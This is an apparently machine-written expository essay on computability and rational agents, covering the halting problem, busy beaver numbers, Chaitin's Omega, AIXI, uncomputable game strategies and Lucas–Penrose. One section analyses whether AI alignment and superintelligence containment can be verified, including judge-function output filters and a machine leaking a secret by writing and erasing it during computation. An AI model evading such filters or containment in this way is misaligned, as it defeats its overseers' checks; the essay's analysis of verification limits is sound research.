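# Computable reasoning about agents and environments that are not computable

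## What does it mean for an agent or an environment to be uncomputable?

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, classifies problems by whether a program could solve them. Theories of rational agency use it because several describe ideals that no program could match, such as Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, and players who reason flawlessly about each other's reasoning. Some theories also allow the world to contain a device that no computer could imitate. Yet the people who study these ideals, and the machines that approximate them, work by computable steps. The question of how much such reasoning can establish has several parts, which the word "uncomputable" tends to obscure.

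### Programs, sequences and probabilities

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Alan Turing gave the standard definition in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes a Turing machine as having finitely many internal states, a tape with as many cells as the work requires, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The program is a fixed table that determines, for each state and symbol, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Since this table can be written as a finite string, all programs can be put in one numbered list, and a single universal machine can run any of them from its description. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and others proposed quite different definitions around the same time, and these turned out to cover the same functions as Turing's, which is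 the main reason mathematicians trust his definition. It sets no limit on time or memory, so a program that needs longer than the age of the universe still counts.

A function is computable if some program, given any input, finishes with the right output. An infinite sequence is computable if some program, given n, returns the nth term. The digits of π form a computable sequence, although nobody will ever compute all of them.

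A random environment counts as computable if its probabilities are computable, even if its outcomes are not. For example, a fair coin is computable because every string of n flips has probability 2⁻ⁿ, although flipping it forever produces, with probability one, an uncomputable sequence of heads and tails. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses as a stock example a coin with chance r of heads, which gives a string of a heads and b tails the probability rᵃ(1−r)ᵇ. A program can output this probability exactly when r = 2/3, and to any number of decimals when r = 1/√2. For some values of r, no program can do either, and the coin is then an uncomputable environment, though no finite run of flips would reveal this.

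### The halting problem and the diagonal argument

Some programs never finish. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops when it finds one will run forever. Nobody could be sure of this until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, more than three centuries after it was stated. The halting problem is to write one program that always finishes and correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program would finish on that input.

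No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose H were such a program. Let D be the program that, on input n, uses H to check whether program number n halts on input n. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "does not halt", D halts. Since D is a program, it has a number, d. D halts on input d exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about D.

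This is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains all the real numbers. Given a list of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, we can define a new function that differs from each fₙ at the input n, and so is not on the list. The same method shows that for any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the earlier bits, there is a computable sequence on which it is wrong every time. A second program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite bit.

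The diagonal argument has a gap that several later constructions use. Let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, where fₙ is the nth function on the list. If the list holds only functions that finish on every input, d cannot be on it, so no program can list all and only the computable functions. If the list holds every program, including those that run forever, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* shows that the contradiction disappears, because d is on the list at some place j and d(j) never finishes. Diagonal arguments produce a contradiction only where the listed objects have definite values. Reflective oracles, which allow agents to reason about each other, avoid contradiction in a related way, by randomising where a fixed answer would be contradictory.

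### Oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

In 1939 Turing asked what a machine could do if it had the answers to an unsolvable problem. His oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine with a second, read-only tape that holds the answers, so that it can look up any of them in a single step. A machine with a halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program halts. It cannot do this for machines that have the same oracle, because the proof above still works when D and every program on the list can consult the oracle. Solving their halting problem takes a stronger oracle, but machines with that oracle have a halting problem that they cannot solve either, and so on without end.

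The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by their logical form. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a set of numbers Σₙ if k belongs to it exactly when a statement of the form "there is a k₁ such that for all k₂ there is a k₃ ..." holds, with n alternating quantifiers followed by a condition that a program can check. A set is Πₙ if the statement starts with "for all" instead.

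"This program halts on input 0" is on the first level because it claims that there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. Running the program can confirm this statement but can never refute it. "This program halts on every input" is on the second level because it claims that for every input there is such a number of steps. Running the program can't confirm this statement, since there are infinitely many inputs, and can't refute it either, since a slow run looks like an endless one. A halting oracle could refute it once a search reached an input on which the program never halts, but it would not decide the question. By Post's theorem, a set is Σₙ exactly when a machine with an oracle for the level below can list its members.

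### Grades of computability

Agents work with probabilities and expected rewards, which are real numbers, and simply dividing real numbers into computable and uncomputable is too coarse. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four grades of computability. In the table, φ(x, k) is the output of a program that always finishes, and a larger k means more computation.

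| Grade of a function f | What the program must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| computable | output f(x) exactly | the number of primes below x |
| estimable | keep φ(x, k) within 1/k of f(x), for every k | √2 |
| lower semicomputable | make φ(x, k) rise towards f(x), never falling | busy beaver numbers; Chaitin's Ω |
| limit-computable | make φ(x, k) tend to f(x) in the end | a ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers |

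Many texts call the estimable functions "computable", which can be confusing. Every estimable function is also lower semicomputable, because we can subtract 1/k from the kth estimate and keep the largest result so far. But some lower semicomputable functions are not estimable, as two famous examples show.

Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver numbers in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state Turing machine that uses only the symbols 0 and 1 and eventually halts when started on a tape full of zeros. For n = 2 there are 6,561 machines, and BB(2) = 6. A program can approach BB(n) from below by running every n-state machine for k steps and reporting the longest run that has ended. Because there are finitely many machines, the report is correct once k is large enough, and it never changes again, but the program has no general way to tell when this has happened. Aaronson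 (2020) explains in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that a program that could compute even an upper bound f(n) on BB(n) could solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is as hard as the general one. It would run the n-state machine in question for f(n) steps, and if the machine was still going, it would never halt. An estimate within 1/3 would supply such a bound, so BB is not estimable.

Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced, is the probability that a program chosen by coin flips halts. Its definition uses a universal machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, and each halting program of length L contributes 2⁻ᴸ to Ω. A program can approach the sum from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the contribution of each one that halts, but it cannot compute how much remains to be added. Someone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could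 wait until the running total reached the number those digits form. Any program of at most n bits that had not yet halted would then never halt, because its contribution of at least 2⁻ⁿ would push the total above Ω. The digits therefore densely encode the halting problem. They are algorithmically random, which means that no program shorter than n bits by more than a fixed constant can print the first n of them.

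Approximations to a limit-computable function converge to its value, but they need not approach it from one known direction. For example, a program can report whether the longest run found so far is odd or even. Its report will eventually settle on the parity of BB(n), but it may flip many times first. (Aaronson listed it as an open problem whether a cleverer program could decide the parity outright.) Ratios behave similarly when the numerator and denominator are both approximated from below, since both rise as the approximations improve. They matter here because the probability of the next observation given the past is a ratio of two probabilities. Leike and Hutter compare the program behind a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point for a preliminary answer, though nobody knows how long is long enough. The limit-computable questions are exactly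 those that a machine with a halting oracle can decide. An ordinary machine cannot decide questions higher in the hierarchy, such as whether a program halts on every input, even in the limit.

### Agents, environments and beliefs

The usual model of agency has two functions, one for the agent and one for the environment. At each step the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's function, called a strategy or policy, maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. The environment maps each history and new action to probabilities over percepts. Either function can have any of the grades above.

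An agent's environment is everything outside it, including other agents. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if the rules of a game and all the opponents' strategies are computable, one program can simulate them all, so each player faces a computable environment. But a single uncomputable opponent may be enough to make every other player's environment uncomputable.

The agent usually does not know which environment it is in. A prior assigns weights to candidate environments, and the mixture is the weighted average of their predictions: ξ = Σ w(ν)·ν, where w(ν) is the weight of candidate ν. Suppose the candidates are a fair coin and a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads, each with weight 1/2. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 under the fair coin and 8/27 under the other. After three heads, the weights therefore become 27/91 and 64/91, and the mixture gives a fourth head a probability of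 about 0.62. Since the sum includes w(ν)·ν and has no negative terms, the mixture assigns every event at least w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns. This property is called dominance, and most proofs that a Bayesian agent learns rely on it.

A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each possible history. This number is typically the sum of the history's rewards, with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite. The expected utility of a strategy in an environment is the sum of each history's utility multiplied by its probability under that strategy and environment. An agent that does not know its environment uses the mixture's probabilities in place of the true ones and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. AIXI does this with a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments.

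In the simplest case, with two actions and no percepts, a deterministic strategy chosen by coin flips is computable with probability zero. Such a strategy is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, in effect the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. Programs can be listed, so the computable strategies can be too. For any ε > 0, we can cover the first strategy on the list with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The intervals have total length at most ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the set of computable strategies has length zero, which is also the probability that coin flips produce one of them.

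The count is less alarming than it looks, because it applies to every kind of finite description. Machines with a halting oracle have finite programs too, so almost all strategies also lie outside the limit-computable grade and every level of the hierarchy. Almost all strategies can't even be defined in any given language, since its finite descriptions also form a list. The uncomputable agents that people write about are rare exceptions with short definitions. Finite tasks are always computable. If an agent lives for a fixed number of steps and has finitely many actions and percepts, its strategy is a finite table, and some program contains that table. Likewise, some program prints BB(5), which is the single number 47,176,870. Aaronson had listed this value as a conjecture, and the bbchallenge community proved it in 2024, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Busy Beaver Frontier* records. A problem is uncomputable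 when no single program can handle every n, every history or every lifetime.

### The reasoner, the thing reasoned about, and the proof

Most disputes in this subject come from confusing the computability of three things: the reasoner, the thing it reasons about, and the proof or description that connects them.

Aaronson proves that BB(n) is always smaller than BB(n+1). If we add a new starting state to the n-state machine that runs longest before halting, and that state takes one step before moving to the old starting state, the new machine runs one step longer. BB is uncomputable, but the proof takes two lines, a program could check it, and a reader can follow it without knowing any value of BB.

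Any sound theory whose axioms a program can list can prove only finitely many busy beaver values, even though every value is a definite integer with a one-sentence definition. For each such theory, there is a machine that searches through the theory's proofs and halts only if it finds a contradiction. Because the theory is sound, the machine never halts. If the theory could prove the value of BB(n) for some n at least as large as the machine's number of states, it could also verify that the machine was still running after BB(n) steps. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

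An agent can also be uncomputable when its environment is computable. Suppose the environment shows the agent a program and offers two bets. Bet A wins with probability 1/2. Bet B wins with probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ if the program halts at step s, and with probability 1/2 if it never halts. Both probabilities can be estimated to any precision by running the program for long enough. But an agent that always takes the better bet, and takes A in a tie, would solve the halting problem by its choices. An agent that only has to come within some fixed ε of the best winning probability can be computable, because rough estimates are enough.

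That human beings are computable does not imply that they can prove things only about computable agents, and a theorem about an ideal agent is no evidence that anything could run that agent. A program can approximate each hypothesis in AIXI's prior from below, but no program can reproduce AIXI itself. The theorems about AIXI are still ordinary mathematics that a proof checker could verify.

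## What can be proved about real agents if they or their surroundings may not be computable?

A proof is a finite argument, so it can be about something that no program computes. For example, an agent might prove that one action is better than another even if it cannot compute the expected utility of either. The busy beaver numbers illustrate what such proofs can and cannot do. Mathematicians have recently added to the known values and narrowed down the point at which the usual axioms of mathematics can no longer determine the values.

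### The proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bbchallenge community proved the value for n = 5, a proof few people expected. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case n = 4 seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady, who settled that case in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for n = 5.

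The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, and each entry can take 21 forms, so there are 21¹⁰ machines, or about 16.7 trillion. Many of them differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that are never used. The proof therefore fills in an entry only when a run reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. The proof must show that each of these either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts.

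A computer can identify the machines that halt by running them. For the others, the community wrote deciders, programs that determine whether machines in a large family halt. A machine's configuration is its tape, its state and the position of its head. To show that a machine never halts, most deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and that no step leads out of. For example, if a machine only ever writes 1 and moves right, its tape always has 1s behind the head and 0s ahead of it, so the head always reads a 0. If the machine never halts on reading a 0, it runs forever.

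No decider can work for all machines, because it would solve the halting problem. The community's deciders could not settle 13 machines, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, needs an argument of almost 7,000 lines in Coq, the proof assistant used to check every step of the whole proof. Volunteers finished translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

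Nobody knows the value of BB(6). Some six-state machines behave like famous unsolved problems in arithmetic, and we can know a great deal about them without knowing whether they halt. A Russian news article, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge University used a system built on the language model Gemini to find rules for 11 such machines and prove them in Lean. Each rule is exact and covers many steps of a run at once, but the rules haven't been enough to determine whether any of the 11 machines halts.

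### Where the axioms run out

Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Anyone who proved the value of BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps, because if it has not halted by then, it never will.

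If a machine searches a sound theory for contradictions, the theory cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n at or above the machine's number of states. Smaller machines therefore give tighter limits. For Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms of mathematics, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson gave the first explicit limit in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, using a machine with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records. The latest, from 21 October 2026, is 215 states; the record had been 432 until ten days earlier. The smallest n from which ZF can no longer prove any value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

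The limit depends on the theory. If we add to ZF the axiom that ZF is consistent, the new theory immediately proves that the 215-state machine never halts. But the new theory also has a limit, and how much we should trust its proof depends on our reasons for believing the added axiom.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem gives a similar limit for Ω. His *From Philosophy to Program Size* states that a theory of complexity N can determine at most N + c binary digits of Ω, where N is the length in bits of the shortest program that lists the theory's theorems and c is a constant. Suppose a theory could determine far more than N digits, starting from the first. We could then write a program that contains the N-bit description of the theory, searches its theorems until it has found, say, N + 1,000,000 digits, and prints them. The program would be only slightly longer than N bits. But because Ω is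 random, a program that prints its first digits must be about as long as the digits it prints, so no such program can exist if the surplus over N is large enough. The limit also applies to scattered digits, since we could add the missing ones to the program using one bit each.

Chaitin worked out the constant for one particular universal machine, and *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives it as 15,328. The actual limit for a given theory is still unknown because N is uncomputable.

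Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) cannot determine even one digit of Ω. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) recounts Cristian Calude's later proof that every Ω number is the halting probability of some universal machine for which ZFC can prove no digit after the opening run of 1s. But *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* states that we can choose a different machine with the same halting probability so that ZFC can prove any finite number of digits we like, which means that what we can prove about an uncomputable object depends on how we describe it.

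### Agents with finite lives

If an agent has a fixed lifetime and finitely many possible actions and percepts, its strategy is a finite table, which a program can contain. For example, if the agent receives one of two percepts after each action and acts ten times, a deterministic strategy needs 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 entries, one for each sequence of percepts it might have received before an action. The table for an agent that received camera images for years would be too large to fit in the universe, but it would still be finite.

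Every finite table of an agent's behavior can be reproduced by some program, but we may not be able to prove which one. Consider an agent that acts once, pressing the left button if the 215-state machine ever halts and the right button if it doesn't. Its table has one entry, so one of two very short programs reproduces it perfectly, but if ZF is sound, ZF cannot prove which one. A single yes-or-no question can be unprovable in some theory, but it is never undecidable in the technical sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" gives the right answer.

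True uncomputability arises when a finite table can't cover every case. An agent with an unlimited lifetime needs a rule instead, and there may be no program that computes the rule. Exact real numbers can also cause uncomputability, for example when an agent must always choose the better of two bets and recognise exact ties. The third source, which matters most for claims about AI, is that a question may be easy to answer for each agent separately even though no general method answers it for all agents.

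Such questions can be hard to answer in practice even for finite machines. A computer with M bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᴹ states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2ᴹ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Checking this takes only about twice the memory, because a counter up to 2ᴹ needs roughly M bits. But the check can take up to 2ᴹ steps, and for just 300 bits of memory that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

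### Rice's theorem

Suppose we want a checker that determines whether any given program ever prints the word LAUNCH. For any machine M, we can write a new program that runs M silently and, if M halts, prints LAUNCH. The new program prints LAUNCH exactly when M halts, so a checker that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same holds for every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. A program that runs forever without output either has the property or lacks it, so we choose a program Q for which the opposite is true. We then write a program that runs M silently and, if M halts, behaves like Q. Whether this program has the property depends only on whether M halts.

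So a checker for a behavioural property must sometimes give a wrong answer, run forever, or give up. Giving up is often acceptable. A checker can approve the programs for which it finds a proof and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Programmers can then write their programs in a form the checker can approve. The same theorem applied to the deciders for BB(5), and the community covered 181 million machines by combining them with 13 separate proofs.

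### Is AI alignment undecidable?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define an AI model as aligned if a computable judge function accepts its output for every input. They point out that, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose instead to build aligned models from parts already proved to have the desired property, joined by operations that preserve it.

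Their simplest design puts a filter on a neural network. A judge function examines each output of the network. If the judge accepts the output, the filter lets it through, and otherwise the filter substitutes a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the judge, whatever the network does inside, provided that the network always finishes. The proof is valid even though nobody understands the system in detail. The weak point is the judge, because someone has to write a function that recognises every bad output, and an agent may do harm through a long series of outputs that each look acceptable.

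The title of the article overstates what halting achieves. For any machine M, one can write a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps, then prints LAUNCH if M has halted and OK otherwise. This program finishes on every input, but it prints LAUNCH on some input if and only if M eventually halts, so no checker can correctly determine for every program of this kind whether it ever prints LAUNCH. Melo and colleagues work through a case in which the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, so a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ of them. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, rightly cautions that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

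Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system but argues that this isn't enough. He appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. He concludes, correctly, that no general checker can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. But an engineer rarely needs a general checker. For example, an ordinary proof by induction can show that a particular sorting program works on lists of every length, although no program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts.

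Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no program can determine for every self-rewriting system whether its next modification will preserve a safety property. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A small example meets his conditions and contradicts this conclusion. Let each modification add 1 to every output of the current program, and let a program be safe if it finishes on every input and never outputs 7. No program can decide in general whether the next modification is safe, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever outputs 6. But if a system's first program outputs 8 on every input, the system will output 9 after one modification, 10 after the next, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line proof shows that it will always be safe.

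*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. In one sense this is true even of a single system. If the system can run any program that a user types in, no method can determine for every input whether it will finish. But this doesn't make every property of the system undecidable. For example, if a filter blocks any output containing LAUNCH, we can prove that the system never prints that word, even though we can't predict which inputs will make it run forever.

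*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from Rice's theorem that no method can decide whether an arbitrary machine is safely contained. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that the theorem covers only what a machine outputs. A machine could also leak a secret while it works, for instance by writing it on its tape and then erasing it, so two machines with the same outputs may not be equally contained. Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to such a property, but the property is still undecidable in all but odd cases. We can write a program that runs an arbitrary machine in an encoding that doesn't reveal the secret, then reveals it only if that machine halts. Deciding whether this program is contained would solve the halting problem.

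For networks that always finish, the obstacle is computing time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which data passes through a fixed number of layers, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. NP-hard means that no known method is fast in the worst case. The result is about whole classes of networks, so a designer may still be able to choose a network that is easy to check.

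### Is the physical world computable?

Some guarantees hold whether or not the world is computable. The proof that a filtered system never prints LAUNCH does not depend on where the inputs come from, so it would hold even if a halting oracle supplied them. It does depend on the hardware running the program correctly. Most claims about how well an agent will perform also require assumptions about what its surroundings can do.

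The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could work out with pencil and paper, given a fixed procedure and unlimited time. It leaves open whether real agents and their surroundings are computable. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Fox defends it by arguing that quantum mechanics appears to underlie all physical processes, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time.

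That argument has gaps, because nobody yet has a complete quantum theory of gravity, and simulation here means estimating the probabilities of outcomes to a chosen precision. General relativity also permits, in theory, universes where a traveller could receive any signal sent by a computer that runs forever, within a finite time by her own clock. She could then learn whether a given program halts. Nobody has shown that our universe contains such a region or that a signal could reach her intact.

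Even simple laws of physics can have uncomputable solutions. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a wave can start from an estimable shape, obey the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, and reach an uncomputable height at a definite place and time. A simple example shows the idea. Run all programs side by side, and let a(1), a(2), a(3) and so on be the numbers of those that halt, in the order in which they do so. Let the wave start at rest, with a height at distance r from the centre, near r = 1, of

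f(r) = Σ 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵃ⁽ᵏ⁾ · sin(2ᵏ(r − 1)),

and let it fade smoothly to zero further in and further out. A program can estimate this shape to any precision, because the kth ripple is never higher than 2⁻ᵏ and the later ones hardly matter. But the ripples become finer as fast as they become lower, so each adds 2⁻ᵃ⁽ᵏ⁾ to the slope at r = 1. The total slope there is a number whose nth binary digit is 1 exactly when program n halts. If the wave travels at one unit of distance per unit of time, the wave equation makes the height at the centre at time 1 equal to f(1) plus the slope at r = 1. Since f(1) = 0, the height is that uncomputable number.

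This refutes the argument that a world governed by simple differential equations must be computable, but it doesn't give anyone a way to build a halting oracle. If the unit of distance is a metre, the fortieth ripple is narrower than an atom, so no real material could carry the wave. An observer who wanted to know whether program 100 halts would also have to measure the height at the centre to within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the difficulty disappears if a program receives the initial slopes as well as the heights, because it can then estimate the later wave.

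Randomness is a more ordinary source of uncomputability. If some quantum events are truly random, an endless record of them is uncomputable with probability one, just as for coin flips. But random events do not let a machine compute any fixed function that an ordinary program cannot. If a machine with a fair coin gives the right value of f(n) with probability above 1/2 for every n, an ordinary program can also compute f. It runs the machine on all sequences of one flip, then of two flips, and so on, until more than half the sequences of some length lead to the same answer. A computable agent in a random world can therefore meet events it could not predict, but it cannot use them to solve the halting problem.

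### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a program F lists exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish. If F is consistent, Gödel's method produces a true sentence G that F never lists. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She can therefore establish a statement that F does not list, which contradicts the assumption.

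Hilary Putnam had already found the gap in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. If F described everything her brain could do in arithmetic, it would be an enormous program, and she might be unable to check its consistency. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that she could be a machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that the mind can never solve.

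The mathematician's own consistency is also doubtful. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought his axioms for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Lucas and Penrose can answer that they mean an ideal mathematician who corrects her mistakes, but then they need a reason to think she can know that she is consistent.

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose supposed that a mathematician believes both that she is a program F and that her reasoning is sound, and he derived a contradiction. He concluded that she is not F, and that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, which would make the physical Church–Turing thesis false. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty that she is sound. Provability logic, which studies what theories can prove about their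 own proofs, makes this problem precise. A reasoner who isn't a program would run into the same contradiction, so deriving it gives no reason to think that the mathematician isn't a program.

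## What is lost if strategies, beliefs and equilibria must all be computable?

Many theorems of game theory and decision theory state that something exists, such as a winning strategy, a best response, an equilibrium or an updated belief. If we admit only computable objects, some of these theorems become false, because some problems have solutions but no computable ones. Other theorems remain true because each problem still has a computable solution, but no single program can find a solution to every problem from its description. This matters much more to an agent that has to find the solution than to a theorist who only needs it to exist.

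### A game that no program can win

Michael Rabin published an example in 1957. Player I names a whole number i. Player II hears it and names a whole number j. Player I then names a third number k, and he wins if g(k) = i + j, where g is a fixed computable function that both players know. Otherwise player II wins. A program can referee this game, since it only has to compute g(k) and compare it with i + j.

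Let G be the set of values that g takes. Player I can win if and only if i + j is in G, by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until g(k) equals the sum. Player II therefore needs a j that puts the sum outside G. Rabin chose g so that G is a simple set, which means that a program can list G, infinitely many numbers lie outside G, and no program can list an infinite set of numbers that all lie outside G.

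Emil Post had shown in 1944 how to build such sets. One version of his construction runs all programs side by side and, for each program number e, puts into G the first number greater than 2ᵉ that program e prints, if there is one. If program e lists an infinite set, it must eventually print a number greater than 2ᵉ, so G contains a member of that set. But only programs 0 to n − 1 can contribute numbers up to 2ⁿ, so G contains at most n such numbers, and infinitely many numbers are left outside G.

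Player II therefore always has a winning reply. Suppose a program could compute one, f(i), for every i. A second program could then list the sums i + f(i), all of which lie outside G. Infinitely many of these sums are different, because i + f(i) is at least i. Since G is simple, no program can list infinitely many numbers outside it, so f is not computable. *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies* (Suppes, 1958) gives this proof in a few lines.

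Player II may need to consider only a few replies. If player I names 1,000, at least one of the eleven replies from 0 to 10 wins, because at most ten numbers up to 1,024 are in G. A program can cross out losing replies as their sums turn up in the list of G, but it cannot determine when it has crossed out the last losing reply.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only his own. In any Nash equilibrium of Rabin's game, player II's strategy must win against every i, since otherwise one of the players could gain by switching. So the game has no Nash equilibrium in which her strategy is computable. Suppes notes that if she uses the same computable strategy in every game, player I can discover how to beat it after finitely many games. He tries different opening numbers and keeps listing G until one of the sums he has seen turns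 up, then always opens with the number that produced that sum.

A halting oracle would be enough for player II, because she could ask whether the search for a k with g(k) = i + j ever ends. Longer games can require much stronger oracles. Blass (1972) studied games in which the players choose numbers forever and a program can determine the winner. He proved that every such game has a winning strategy in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, which extends the arithmetical hierarchy beyond its finite levels, but that no single level contains winning strategies for all of these games.

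### Best responses in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The players repeat the game forever. A best response to a strategy is a strategy that earns at least as much against it as any other.

Vicki Knoblauch proved in 1994 that, when success is measured by long-run average payoff, some computable strategies in this game have best responses but no computable ones. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses a construction based on two sets of numbers. A contains n if program n halts on input n with output 0, and B contains n if it halts on input n with any other output.

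No program can sort A from B, even if it may give either answer for numbers in neither set. Suppose program number m always finished and output 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. If it outputs 0 on input m, then m is in A, so it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, then m is in B, so it should have output 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the construction gives a strategy that tests the other player in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In round 2ᵗ the other player must cooperate if t is in A and defect if t is in B, and may do either if t is in neither. In all other rounds the other player must cooperate. The strategy cooperates until it finds a mistake and then defects forever. It can't check a move in a test round immediately, because program t may still be running, so it keeps running the programs as the game goes on and may punish a mistake billions of rounds later.

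A player who makes no mistakes averages 3, because test rounds become so rare that they do not affect the average. A player who makes a mistake averages at most 1. Every computable player eventually makes one, since otherwise a program could play out the game and use the player's answers to sort A from B. No computable strategy therefore comes within less than 2 of the best response's payoff, so we can't even approximate the best response computably. Dargaj and Simonsen also cite a result by Fortnow and Whang that even an examiner strategy that runs in polynomial time can be enough to deny every computable opponent a nearly optimal payoff.

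Dargaj and Simonsen's argument applies beyond the prisoner's dilemma, to any game in which the responding player has at least two moves and can sometimes earn more than his minmax payoff. That payoff is the most he can earn in one round if the other player makes the move that is worst for him. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition because every move can be beaten, so the minmax payoff is already a win. A player who can simulate a computable opponent wins every round of that game.

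A strategy can lack a best response for reasons unrelated to computability. Suppose a strategy defects until the other player first cooperates. If that happens in round t, the strategy then defects only in rounds divisible by t + 1. The other player can then average (4t + 1)/(t + 1) per round by defecting from then on. Cooperating for the first time in a later round always raises this average, but never cooperating earns only 1 per round, so no best response exists.

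When players discount later rounds, a best response always exists, because late punishments matter less. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a punishment that begins 100 rounds from now has less than a thirty-thousandth of the weight of one that begins today. In 1996, John Nachbar and William Zame used the same pair of sets to prove that the best response may still be uncomputable. In their examples, the two strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, so the difficulty does not depend on one player behaving strangely.

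But with discounting, a computable player facing a computable opponent can come as close to the best payoff as he likes. Rounds far in the future hardly count, so he can simulate the opponent, try every plan for the next T rounds, and follow the best one. With a discount factor of 0.9, T = 57 is enough to come within 0.01 of the best possible discounted average. Without shortcuts, he would have to compare 2⁵⁷ plans, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

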